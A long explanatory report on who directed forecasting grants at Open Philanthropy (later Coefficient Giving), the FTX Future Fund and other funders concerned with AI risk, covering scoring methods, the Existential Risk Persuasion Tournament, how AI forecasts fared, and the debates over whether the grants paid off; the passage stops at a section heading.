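# Who directed forecasting grants at Open Philanthropy, the FTX Future Fund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and other funders

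## What forecasting grants pay for, and why funders worried about AI made them

Judgmental forecasting means using human judgment to estimate the probabilities of future events when no statistical model settles the answer. For example, a forecaster might give a ceasefire a 70% chance of holding until June, and someone checks in June whether it did. From about 2019, a handful of philanthropic funders paid for websites, research and software meant to make such forecasts better and more useful. These funders worried that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do roughly any job a human can, might arrive within decades. They thought it might pose an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential.

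The five funders that matter most here are Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025), the FTX Future Fund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Long-Term Future Fund and ACX Grants. They differed considerably in whose money they spent and who could approve grants, but much less in what they funded.

### Scoring a probability

A 70% forecast is neither right nor wrong when the event happens, so forecasters need other ways to keep score. One is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a person is well calibrated, about 70% of the things they gave a 70% chance should have come true. Calibration alone is too easy a test because, as Muehlhauser (2019) pointed out in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, anyone can look well calibrated by giving 50% to the toss of a fair coin.

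The Brier score is harder to game. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), averaged over all questions, and lower is better. A 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. Answering 50% to every question scores 0.25.

The score also rewards forecasters for stating the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes the chance is q but states p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is smallest when p equals q. A forecaster who believes the chance is 70% has an expected score of 0.21 if they say 70%, and 0.25 if they say 90% to sound decisive.

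Comparisons only make sense on the same questions, since a weather forecaster has an easier job than someone forecasting rare disasters. Tournaments deal with this by setting everyone the same list. The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the best-known series, the Good Judgment Project, and the people with unusually accurate records became known as superforecasters. They are a small group: about 1.5% of volunteers who were keen enough to enter in the first place, according to *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024). Pooling many people's answers helps further. The same paper gives a Brier score of 0.146 for superforecasters' combined forecasts and 0.195 for those of ordinary participants. (Some tournaments add up the squared gap over every possible answer, which doubles the figure for a yes-or-no question, so scores from different tournaments may not compare.)

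### What the money bought

Coefficient Giving describes its forecasting grants as support for platforms and tools, research on methods, tournaments, and efforts to get forecasts into high-stakes decisions. Across all five funders, the grants are simpler to sort by what the recipient delivered: a platform, research, a tool, or forecasts on selected questions.

Metaculus, the main platform, is a website that collects many people's probabilities on set questions and combines them. It also runs tournaments for organisations that want answers on a particular subject. Good Ventures' *Metaculus — Platform Development (2024)* records that Open Philanthropy recommended $2.75 million for it in April 2024, hoping to improve forecasts on AI, biosecurity and other subjects. Good Ventures is the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, and the source of most of Open Philanthropy's money. Manifold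 is a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens and the price serves as the probability. Its traders use play money, and any user can open a market on nearly anything.

The main recipient of research grants is the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which Tetlock and Josh Rosenberg co-founded. It recruits experts and superforecasters for studies, many of them on AI, and works on difficult forecasts, such as those involving very small probabilities or very distant dates.

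Grants for tools vary more. The Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI), a nonprofit, writes software for estimating in ranges and probabilities, chiefly a small programming language called Squiggle. The company FutureSearch received $606,600 in March 2024 to build a public test of how well language models forecast geopolitical events. According to Good Ventures' *FutureSearch* (2024), that grant came from a call for tests of AI agents, under the heading of risks from advanced AI, so a count of grants labelled "forecasting" will miss some that fund forecasting work.

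The most direct thing funders can buy is forecasts. Good Judgment Inc., a company that grew out of Tetlock's project, sells superforecasters' answers to questions its clients set. FRI also does some commissioned forecasting, including work for Coefficient Giving's own grantmaking.

### The argument from AI risk

Suppose a funder wants to reduce the danger from AI and can either pay for doctoral students, who will be useful in six or seven years, or for policy work that might matter next year. The choice turns on when powerful AI arrives and on how dangerous it is likely to be. Every such grant therefore rests on a forecast, whether or not anyone writes it down. (The Future Fund did write its own down, and invited the public to change its mind.)

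Nobody can check these forecasts in time. A forecast of a 3% chance of extinction by 2100, for example, can't be scored before 2100. Luke Muehlhauser, then at Open Philanthropy, looked for evidence of how accurate past forecasts made ten or more years ahead had been, and found very little. Many were too vague to judge, such as a 1964 prediction that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988. Few came with a stated degree of confidence, and most could not be compared with a simple baseline, such as extending the existing trend. Muehlhauser also commissioned a new study of old long-range forecasts, but its results were hard to learn from too.

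The work therefore turned to nearer questions. If two camps disagree about 2100, both can forecast the next few years, and the camp whose forecasts score better can be given more weight. Rosenberg, FRI's chief executive, made a version of this case in 2026 in a reply to *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, an essay that set off a dispute over whether the grants had been worthwhile. People in AI safety tend to expect much faster and stranger change than typical experts do, and Rosenberg argued that comparing the two groups' forecasts helps show how far to trust each.

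A weakness in this argument is that skill on short-range questions may not carry over to long-range ones. Most questions in the Good Judgment Project ran for one to six months. An earlier Tetlock study asked experts about events up to 25 years off, but when he published it in 2005, only a few of the ten-year forecasts had come due. Accuracy fell toward chance at around five years, though Muehlhauser found the drop was smaller than commonly believed. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock wrote in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that forecasting tournaments are "misaligned with the goal of producing actionable forecasts of existential risk", because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good proxies for distant outcomes are hard to find.

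Another problem is that knowing a probability may not change any decision. A funder who learns that the risk is 1% rather than 3% might make the same grants if the field is short of money either way. A high probability also doesn't help a funder choose grants if nothing can be done about the risk.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

FRI tried all this in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran from June to October 2022. The tournament had 169 participants, about half of them superforecasters and half experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and related subjects. Participants first forecast alone, then joined separate online teams of superforecasters or experts. FRI later merged the teams and had everyone argue and forecast again. Many participants put in dozens of hours, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023).

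Forecasts about 2100 can't be checked in time to pay people for accuracy, so on questions beyond 2030, participants also had to predict what the other superforecasters and experts would say. Those who came closest earned a better score, a method FRI calls reciprocal scoring. FRI also gave prizes for persuasive written reasons.

Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with FRI, reports that the median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while the median AI expert put it at 3%. Extinction here includes a fall in population below 5,000. For a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the median was 2.13% among superforecasters and 12% among AI experts. The two groups disagreed most about AI.

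"Few minds were changed", FRI wrote in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, even among the most active participants, and even though participants were offered money to persuade others. One participant, commenting under the announcement, recalled waiting more than a week for replies from teammates, most of whom used anonymous usernames, which probably made persuasion harder. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest another explanation, that people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when an embarrassing score is a more distant prospect. In their data, the strongest believers in AI risk gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

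A figure like 0.38% probably deserves little weight. Those who did best at reciprocal scoring gave even lower risks, but superforecasters did well at it mainly by predicting other superforecasters, a small group who talk to each other a lot. FRI also asked the general public about extinction, and found that answers were six orders of magnitude lower when people gave odds ("1 in so many") instead of percentages. An FRI employee guessed that the tournament's participants were less suggestible, but nobody had tested this on them.

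The two groups' probabilities of extinction differed eightfold, but this made little difference to where they would direct additional money. When FRI asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 for reducing existential risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. They did the same with the time of 100 new researchers. Superforecasters put AI second, behind nuclear weapons, only when dividing an imaginary $50 billion in a world where nobody was yet spending anything.

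By mid-2025 FRI could score 38 of the 172 questions, and it published the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Both groups had badly underestimated AI. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. If the question is scored as yes-or-no, those forecasts get Brier scores of about 0.95 and 0.84, where lower is better and a 50% forecast would get 0.25. Across that result and three standard tests of language models, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

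The rest of the scores do not support trusting the experts more about extinction too. Over all 38 questions the two groups were almost equally accurate, partly because the experts' tendency to expect rapid change made them less accurate on other questions. They expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, the superforecasters expected $4.50, and the real figure was $7.50. Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two crude rules, "nothing will change" and "the trend will continue", though taking the median of everyone's answers improved accuracy considerably.

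FRI's most important finding for funders was that participants' accuracy over the past three years had almost no correlation with how worried they were about risks by 2100. The early scores therefore did not show funders whose long-run forecasts to believe. The first batch had only 38 questions. The next comes due in 2030 and includes whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists (superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%).

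A smaller follow-up had the same difficulty. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people chosen because they disagreed about the risk of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100. One group put the risk at 20% and the other at 0.12%. The institute asked them to find questions about near-term events whose answers would bring their estimates closer, but they expected the best question they found to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point.

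Forecasts one year ahead have been more accurate. In a separate survey about AI progress during 2025, the median respondent expected a top score of 40% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, and the actual score was 40.7%. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that most of the other medians were fairly close, though one, for a cybersecurity test, was off by 20 points. But in this survey too, according to a comment on the 2026 essay, respondents who expected powerful AI before 2030 scored about the same as those who expected it later. Rosenberg, for FRI, conceded in 2026 that typical experts and superforecasters had often underestimated AI's progress, and said FRI was now trying to identify the individuals who forecast better.

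### The five funders

Two of the five funders reorganised in 2026. Coefficient Giving closed its Forecasting Fund on March 30, though it still makes some forecasting grants from other budgets. Responsibility for forecasting grants there had earlier passed from Muehlhauser's AI governance team to a dedicated forecasting team (Tereick 2024, *New Grantmaking Program*). The Long-Term Future Fund, which has made more than 820 grants since 2017, is closing altogether. Its parent organisation, EA Funds, is replacing it with a Transformative AI Fund that will also consider forecasting.

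| Funder | Source of money | Who decided | Active in forecasting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, later Coefficient Giving | Mostly Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, through Good Ventures | Luke Muehlhauser's team; from August 2023 Benjamin Tereick, later with Javier Prieto | By 2019 to the present; separate fund closed March 2026 |
| FTX Future Fund | Sam Bankman-Fried and colleagues at the cryptocurrency exchange FTX | Nick Beckstead's team, with regrantors (outsiders given budgets to recommend grants) | 2022 |
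| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Mostly Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype | Evaluators and funders jointly, through a procedure called the S-process | From the early 2020s |
| Long-Term Future Fund | Donations, large and small | A committee of fund managers, most recently under Caleb Parikh | 2019 to 2026 |
| ACX Grants | The blogger Scott Alexander and other donors | Scott Alexander, with advisers | From late 2021, in occasional rounds |

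## Open Philanthropy and Coefficient Giving: from Luke Muehlhauser to Benjamin Tereick

Open Philanthropy began making forecasting grants in 2015 but did not hire anyone to lead the work until 2023. Before that, the decisions fell to Luke Muehlhauser's AI governance team, and forecasting was something of a sideline. A commenter who had contacted Muehlhauser in January 2023 recalled hearing that there would be no new forecasting grants until someone filled the post. (Metaculus did get more money that April.)

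Benjamin Tereick took the post in August 2023. His Coefficient Giving staff profile, *Benjamin Tereick*, lists a doctorate in economics and a fellowship at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, where he studied how to reward people for forecasts about the distant future or about catastrophes, and how to combine their answers. Javier Prieto, who had written a 2022 report on the accuracy of Open Philanthropy's own forecasts, moved over full-time from Muehlhauser's team. Grantmakers often make these forecasts about a grant's results when they approve it. In February 2024, Tereick announced that he and Prieto were the whole forecasting team as of January. They also ran the internal forecasting system and arranged forecasts for colleagues who wanted them.

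### The grants

| Date | Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | Metaculus | $5.5 million | Forecasting as a public good |
| By June 2023 | FRI | $6,305,675 over three years | A new forecasting platform and tests of forecasting techniques |
| March 2024 | FutureSearch | $606,600 | A test of language models' geopolitical forecasts |
| April 2024 | Metaculus | $2.75 million | Improvements to its platform |

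The two largest grants here predate Tereick. Gaia (2022) announced the first in *Metaculus Awarded $5.5M Grant to Advance Forecasting as a Public Good*. The second followed a smaller grant in October 2021 that let Philip Tetlock plan the new institute. Open Philanthropy said the second grant was meant to improve public policy and reduce existential risk. It also supported a forecasting platform called INFER through another early recipient, ARLIS, a University of Maryland laboratory for intelligence and security research.

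In spring 2024, Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting* page listed 22 grants worth more than $26 million, an average of about $1.2 million each. By late 2025 the total had grown to 31 grants worth more than $44 million, so the nine new grants averaged about $2 million. A commenter put the total for grants made in 2025 at $15.9 million, which would mean most of the growth came in the program's last full year.

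These totals leave out work that Open Philanthropy filed under AI risk, such as FutureSearch's. Another is the $100,000 it recommended for FRI to work with Jacob Steinhardt's lab on a forecasting test for language models. A third, according to Longterm Wiki's *Hypermind — AI Forecasting Tournament*, is a $121,124 contract with the forecasting company Hypermind for a tournament on AI development, covering computer hardware, test scores, research trends and economic effects.

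### How the program tied forecasting to AI

The forecasting team belonged to Open Philanthropy's Global Catastrophic Risks portfolio, though it was also open to projects on global health. Its first program page didn't mention AI. There, Open Philanthropy criticized politicians, officials and managers for making huge decisions based on vague impressions, and proposed probabilities and scorekeeping as the remedy. By late 2025, its *Forecasting* page gave AI and biotechnology as examples of subjects where acting on false beliefs could be catastrophic, and included a second goal of making sure decision-makers take the forecasts into account. The platforms and tools named had changed from Metaculus, Hypermind and INFER to Metaculus, Mantic (a startup that builds AI forecasters) and Sage (a maker of forecasting tools).

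Tereick confirmed in 2024 that Open Philanthropy had also made past forecasting grants partly to inform its own decisions, and he expected this to matter for future grants.

The program's last big project was Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals*, which closed in February 2026. Coefficient Giving planned to spend $8–10 million, mostly in grants of $100,000 to $1 million, on two kinds of work. The first was AI that makes forecasts or helps with part of the job, such as breaking a vague question into parts that someone can later check. The second was AI for sound reasoning, including fact-checking tools, tests of whether models flatter their users, and software that reads an argument and suggests bets the two sides could make.

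In the call, Coefficient Giving asked for AI that would make forecasts more accurate or more relevant to important decisions. An accurate forecast isn't always relevant. For instance, a candidate's chance of winning an election might rise from 45% to 60% without giving most people a reason to act differently. Coefficient Giving preferred conditional forecasts, such as what emissions would be if a government adopted a certain carbon tax.

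Coefficient Giving was worried about AI, which made it awkward to pay people to improve AI systems. In the call, it acknowledged that such projects might speed up AI in general, by producing useful training data or by giving developers another test to optimize for. But it noted that the sums were modest and that the work concerned particular uses of models rather than their basic abilities. The tools might also make AI more transparent and better calibrated, and Coefficient Giving avoided rewarding skills useful for deception or for acting independently. It thought the net effect was more likely to be good than bad.

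The point about scale is persuasive, since $10 million is tiny next to what AI companies spend. The rest of the argument is less persuasive, because in the same call the forecasting team asked for large sets of questions to train AI forecasters on and was open to new tests of their accuracy, the two routes to faster progress it had just named. The team also gave no probability for the harm, which is a little odd for forecasters.

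The call included a prediction that AI forecasters might reach the level of superforecasters before 2030. Within months, in July 2026, FRI announced that AI agents had probably drawn level with skilled human forecasters on its own benchmark, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). (De Neufville works with a company that sells AI forecasts.) At Metaculus, a team of professionals beat the ten best bots by about 20 points a question in the second quarter of 2025. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) puts the margin in summer 2026 at 0.26 points, far too small to distinguish from luck.

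It is less clear how well AI does on the conditional questions that Coefficient Giving most wanted answered. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, written after talking to people at FRI, Alexander (2026) puts these questions first among the remaining challenges.

### The 2024 dispute: Lifland and Tereick

The program's announcement in February 2024 started a long argument on the forum of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Eli Lifland made the most detailed objections. He belonged to the forecasting group Samotsvety, had ties to Sage, and was doing AI forecasting research of a kind the program wouldn't cover.

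Lifland's main complaint was that, given a roughly 15% chance of superintelligent AI by about 2027, most of Open Philanthropy's forecasting grants had much lower expected value than its AI safety grants. Tereick replied to the critics together, pointing out that forecasting had taken only about 1% of Open Philanthropy's spending. That is a fair answer to anyone who thinks forecasting took too much of the budget, but it doesn't address Lifland's objection, which was about the value of each dollar.

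Lifland also found little public sign that Metaculus or INFER had helped important decision-makers. Tereick conceded that judgmental forecasting had been less successful than one might have expected ten years earlier. But he said the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had changed some people's beliefs, which had in turn affected some careers and some funding. He also denied that the money had gone overwhelmingly to platforms, since one of the largest grants went to FRI.

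Another commenter suggested that if forecasts are useful, companies should be paying consultants' rates for them. Someone replied that executives may not want good forecasts, because they personally gain little from them and could look foolish. Tereick said that working out how to do judgmental forecasting well is expensive and everyone can copy the result, so no single company has much reason to pay for it. He added that his team would ask applicants why their project wasn't a business, and would do so far more often than grantmakers in other areas.

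A third objection was that superforecasters are "not magic". Nobody would ask them for the best move in a chess game, and Lifland wasn't sure whether long-range questions about AI are more like chess or the geopolitical questions for which superforecasters became known. Lifland guessed that 30–60% of people working full-time on AI safety could become superforecasters if they put in the time.

The two disagreed less about what to fund next. Lifland put AI tools for forecasting and reasoning at the top of a list of promising grants, and the later call for proposals was for exactly such tools. Its acknowledgements include Lifland, Josh Rosenberg and Ezra Karger of FRI, and Ozzie Gooen of QURI. The field is small, and the people best placed to advise a funder are often potential grantees.

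### The 2026 dispute: Abramovitch, Rosenberg and others

Marcus Abramovitch wrote *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* after about a year as the top-ranked forecaster on Manifold and some profitable betting on real-money markets. The essay acknowledges that this gave Abramovitch a reason to want forecasting to look useful. It argues that funders connected with effective altruism had spent close to $100 million on forecasting without tangible results, whereas farm animal campaigns had gotten hens out of cages and malaria charities had saved lives. Abramovitch wrote that funders may reasonably bet on long shots but have to stop when those bets fail.

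The $100 million is a rough figure. Coefficient Giving's program accounted for less than half of it, and the rest must have come from other funders, investments in companies such as Manifold, and grants filed under other headings. The essay also said that the Swift Centre, a forecasting consultancy, had received millions. A staff member replied that it had not, and that most of its income came from clients. Abramovitch accepted the correction and explained that the totals came from Open Philanthropy's spreadsheets.

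Rosenberg (2026), *Comment on "Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It"*, answers the charge that forecasting has achieved nothing. Rosenberg runs FRI, which depends on these grants, and says so at the start. Rosenberg's main claim is that FRI has influenced AI companies' scaling policies, which set out the safeguards a company will have in place before it builds or releases more capable models. Rosenberg also says that FRI has advised senior US national security officials and informed research at American and British agencies, but cannot publish most of the details.

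Some of the work is public. METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, ran a pilot study with FRI on how far AI might speed up AI research and where experts disagree about it (METR 2025). Rosenberg's clearest example of influence on a funder is Open Philanthropy's call for better AI benchmarks. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament's forecasts implied that AI would soon max out most existing benchmarks, and that the results would not settle the disagreements about AI's impact. Open Philanthropy told FRI that this played a part in its decision to launch the call. This is decent evidence that a forecast changed what a funder did, though it doesn't show whether the new benchmarks were worth the money.

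Critics questioned the unpublished part. One argued that the companies' scaling policies were poor anyway, and that superforecasters' low estimates of extinction risk might have made them worse. Rosenberg replied that FRI's work for the companies had mostly concerned biological and cybersecurity risks, on which superforecasters and specialists largely agree. In the comments under *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, Rosenberg added that FRI shows its case studies mainly to its funders, who judge their value. Abramovitch answered that people whose jobs depend on forecasting should assume they overrate it. That is good advice, but it doesn't show that the case studies are wrong, and outsiders can't check them.

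The criticism that seems to have advanced the discussion most came from a commenter who noticed that Rosenberg's reply would contain little without its arguments about AI. If the case for FRI depends on AI, funders should compare it with other AI safety work, where it faces stiffer competition. Rosenberg largely agreed, since most of FRI's money had gone to AI-related projects, and proposed treating "AI measurement" as its own category alongside technical safety research and governance.

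A grantmaker at Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving and has made many forecasting grants, thought the argument was lumping together four kinds of work:

- research into more accurate methods;
- attempts to spread the practice, for example through new platforms;
- building forecasting into influential institutions;
- support for groups whose forecasts are useful to everyone.

The grantmaker, a superforecaster, doubted that more precision was worth paying for, because no important institution would act differently on a 65% forecast than on a 63% one. The grantmaker saw more promise in supporting institutions. Founders Pledge had recently funded a forecasting practice at a security think tank, and almost everyone the grantmaker interviewed beforehand valued having to ask precise questions and bring disagreements into the open, and saw good forecasts as nearly a by-product.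 These benefits are a plausible defence of some forecasting grants, but this defence differs from the argument that funders need to know how likely an AI catastrophe is. The grantmaker also thought it too early to say whether the work had been worthwhile.

### How the forecasts about AI turned out

Rosenberg's case relies heavily on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI's) attempt to record what people expect from AI before it happens. FRI's *Introducing LEAP* describes a three-year survey of more than 300 AI experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public, in which FRI asks new questions about once a month. FRI's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers a round on catastrophes that kill more than a tenth of humanity, losses from cybercrime, and the chance that a major government restricts the release of an AI model. In 2026, according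 to FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the panel returned for the first time to a question from its opening round, on how much AI will have affected society by 2040.

FRI corrected the wording of one of its first results after readers spotted a problem. It had described three scenarios for AI progress by 2030 and asked panelists what share of the panel would eventually pick each one as the best match for what happened. It then reported the average answer for the fastest scenario, 23%, as that scenario's probability. The expected share can differ from the probability, because someone certain that progress will be moderate might still expect a few other panelists to call it rapid.

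In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who joined the panel in August 2025, scored 18 months of forecasts. He found in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic.

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
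|---|---|---|
| Top score on FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Top score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

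Todd's two forecasts in the table were higher than most of the panel's. Mathematics produced the worst misses. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are among the most famous open problems in mathematics, and AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though Todd notes that formal validation could take several years. If the solution holds up, the experts' 60% forecast would get a respectable Brier score of 0.16, because their question ran until 2040. Todd's 7% forecast of a solution by the end of 2027 would score 0.86.

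Todd was assessing their own work and had argued in early 2025 that AGI might arrive by 2030, so the conclusion suited them. But the numbers are easy to check, and several of them count against Todd. Most forecasters were right, though, to expect no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

This record gives some support to both sides of the dispute over grants. A funder who relied on superforecasters in 2025 would have planned for slower progress than occurred, which supports Lifland's doubts about using them for AI. One of the more accurate forecasts was *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that Lifland co-wrote, and events have moved at about 70–90% of its pace. But Todd could make the comparison only because FRI had asked people for numbers and kept them. Making such comparisons possible is much of the purpose Rosenberg gives for the research, but this doesn't show whether anyone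 made a better grant or wrote a better policy because of it.

### The closure

On February 25, 2026, less than three weeks after the deadline for proposals, Coefficient Giving added a note to the call saying that it was winding down the Forecasting Fund. It said it would still evaluate the proposals but expected to fund fewer than planned. The fund closed on March 30. Coefficient Giving still makes "key forecasting grants" through other funds, but names only one of them, Navigating Transformative AI.

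Coefficient Giving has not said publicly why it closed the fund, which proposals it funded in the end, or who now decides on forecasting grants. Abramovitch's essay appeared after the closure, so it can't have been the cause. Abramovitch was glad that the fund closed, but expected Coefficient Giving to still make at least $5 million in forecasting grants in 2026 or 2027. Another commenter thought the change would improve the grants, because forecasting projects would presumably have to meet the same standards as other projects in whichever fund paid for them.

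## The FTX Future Fund: Nick Beckstead's team and its regrantors

The FTX Future Fund opened in late February 2022 and had shut down by mid-November. Its team of five gave more than a hundred outsiders, called regrantors, their own budgets for recommending grants. The regrantors chose more of the fund's forecasting grants, by dollar value, than the team did.

Nick Beckstead ran the Future Fund, the part of the FTX Foundation meant to improve humanity's long-term prospects. He had been a program officer at Open Philanthropy, where he oversaw much of its work on global catastrophic risks, and became chief executive of the FTX Foundation in November 2021, according to the EA Forum's *Nick Beckstead* page. The fund named three other team members at launch: Leopold Aschenbrenner, Ketan Ramakrishnan and William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism. Avital Balwit joined a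 few months later.

Public information only partly shows how the five divided the work. Aschenbrenner introduced the regranting program with Beckstead and answered questions about it. Ramakrishnan followed up with at least one applicant who had never heard back. All five put their names to the fund's June report and its prize for arguments about AI.

Most of the money came from Sam Bankman-Fried, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Blockworks' *FTX Launches Philanthropic Fund With Plans To Deploy at Least $100M* lists three of his colleagues as major contributors: Caroline Ellison of Alameda Research, his trading firm, and Gary Wang and Nishad Singh of FTX. They planned to give away at least $100 million in 2022, and perhaps as much as $1 billion if they found enough good projects.

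The team published a wish list for forecasting, which Nuño Sempere's forecasting newsletter reprinted in March 2022. It included forecasts ten or more years ahead, prediction markets that had regulators' approval and included questions about AI, and a "superforecasting institute" where good forecasters could make a career. The most specific idea was to take a hundred charts from Our World in Data, a website of statistics on global development, and have superforecasters predict each chart's values in one, three, ten, thirty and a hundred years.

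Sempere hoped the fund would back small, experimental projects such as Manifold, and thought it would be a bad sign if money went to Tetlock's collaborators or to projects that dealt with large bureaucracies. The fund later supported both Manifold and the Tetlock offshoot Good Judgment Inc.

### Three routes to a grant

*Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues, 2022) reported 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. The last column of this table covers what the fund called "epistemic institutions".

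| Route | Who chose | All grants | Epistemic institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff-led | The team | 25, worth $73 million | None |
| Open call | The team and its advisers, from more than 1,700 applications | 69, worth $26 million | 9, worth $3 million |
| Regranting | Regrantors, and some outsiders who could recommend grants but had no budget | 168, worth $31 million | 12, worth $4 million |
| Total | | 262, worth $132 million | 21, worth $8 million |

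(The columns don't quite add up because of rounding.) The $8 million is a poor measure of forecasting grants. The category was wider than forecasting and probably included projects such as a $500,000 one to label misinformation and bad reasoning in news articles. But the fund may also have counted some forecasting work under AI.

Still, the table shows that the team spent more than half the money on projects it found on its own. None of that money went to epistemic institutions, and forecasters got their funding by applying or by knowing a regrantor.

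*The Future Fund's Regranting Program* (Aschenbrenner and Beckstead, 2022) explains that large funders often don't know about the best opportunities, so the fund enlisted people with other networks to find them. The first 21 regrantors started in February and the rest in April, with budgets from $100,000 to a few million dollars. The team screened their recommendations, mainly for possible harm and conflicts of interest, and usually answered within 72 hours. The fund paid regrantors according to how much they granted and how well, and part of the pay depended on whether the fund later supported the same projects itself.

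By June, more than half of the regrantors had made no grants, while a few had spent their whole budget and gotten more. The team thought it would not have known about most of the projects they funded without them. But it estimated that about 80% of the money had gone to grants it would have been happy to make without deferring to anyone. Regrantors were apparently more useful for finding projects than for judging them differently from the team. The open call took the team more than twice as much time per dollar as regranting, and the team had no plans to hold another one soon.

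### Which regrantors are known

The fund kept its list of regrantors private. When someone asked for the names, Aschenbrenner replied that there were no plans to publish them "for now". Readers of the June report suggested reasons for keeping them private: applicants would otherwise flood the regrantors with emails, flatter them at parties, or design projects to suit a particular person's tastes. Regrantors could fund people they knew if they disclosed any conflict of interest to the fund, but because the list was private, outsiders could not check how often this happened.

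Linchuan Zhang, one of the few regrantors whose names became public, led the investment in Manifold. He also worked for the Long-Term Future Fund. He offered Manifold $250,000 at first and another $750,000 if it could raise the same amount elsewhere. Manifund, the grantmaking charity that grew out of Manifold, praised that early decision in its 2026 post *Who we'd like as regrantors*, while admitting that it might be biased.

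Clearer Thinking, which makes free tools for better reasoning, did its regranting in public. Its team assessed more than 630 proposals and picked 37 finalists, according to its *Opportunities that surprised us*. Its founder, Spencer Greenberg, made the final decisions. Manifold's *Predict CTR* describes a tournament with $10,000 in prizes for forecasting which finalists Greenberg would fund.

The fund did not say who had recommended its regrants to the Swift Centre, QURI or AI Impacts.

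### The forecasting grants

| Recipient | Route | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swift Centre | Regrantor | $2 million | A director and a team of paid forecasters |
| Manifold | Regrantor | $1 million (investment) | Its play-money prediction market |
| Sage | Open call | $700,000 | A pilot platform and a paid forecasting team |
| Manifold | Open call | $500,000 | Markets whose winnings go to charity |
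| Global Guessing | Open call | $336,000 | Forecasts about the war in Ukraine |
| Good Judgment Inc. | Open call | $300,000 | Forecasts for ten Our World in Data charts |
| AI Impacts | Regrantor | Up to $250,000 | A new round of a survey of AI experts |
| Peter Hrosso | Open call | $230,000 | Training language models on prediction-market questions |
| QURI | Regrantor | $200,000 | Its programming language, Squiggle |
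| Confido Institute | Regrantor | $190,000 | An app for sharing forecasts within a group |
| Nathan Young | Open call | $182,000 | A website for writing forecasting questions together |
| J. Peter Scoblic | Regrantor | $25,000 | Questions and forecasts about nuclear war |

These grants total about $5.9 million, of which regrantors chose about $3.7 million. The total leaves out a grant to Metaculus, which used it for a tournament in October 2022.

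Most of these projects had no special connection to AI. Manifold's charity markets, for example, were a way around American regulators, who had shut down earlier markets that used real money. In its application to the fund, *Predicting for Good*, Manifold Markets proposed letting people bet real money as long as any winnings went to charity.

Three grantees took up the wish-list idea about Our World in Data. Good Judgment took on ten charts, the Swift Centre planned to forecast some, and Metaculus chose thirty measures, including carbon dioxide emissions, nuclear stockpiles and the performance of supercomputers. Metaculus offered $20,000 in prizes for accuracy on the one-year and three-year questions and for good written analysis on questions ten to a hundred years out. Our World in Data helped Metaculus with the project but turned down a grant from the fund because of unspecified "red flags",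 according to Financial Advisor's *Sam Bankman-Fried's Red Flags Were Seen In All Corners Of His Empire*.

The AI Impacts grant, which had the most direct bearing on AI risk, was for repeating a 2016 survey that asked AI researchers when machines would outperform people. In a 2026 comment under *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, Josh Rosenberg of FRI cited the AI Impacts survey as an example of forecasts that have shaped careers and public debate. The grant was for no more than $250,000 and may have been one of the better bargains on the list, though being widely cited doesn't make the survey accurate.

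### The AI Worldview Prize

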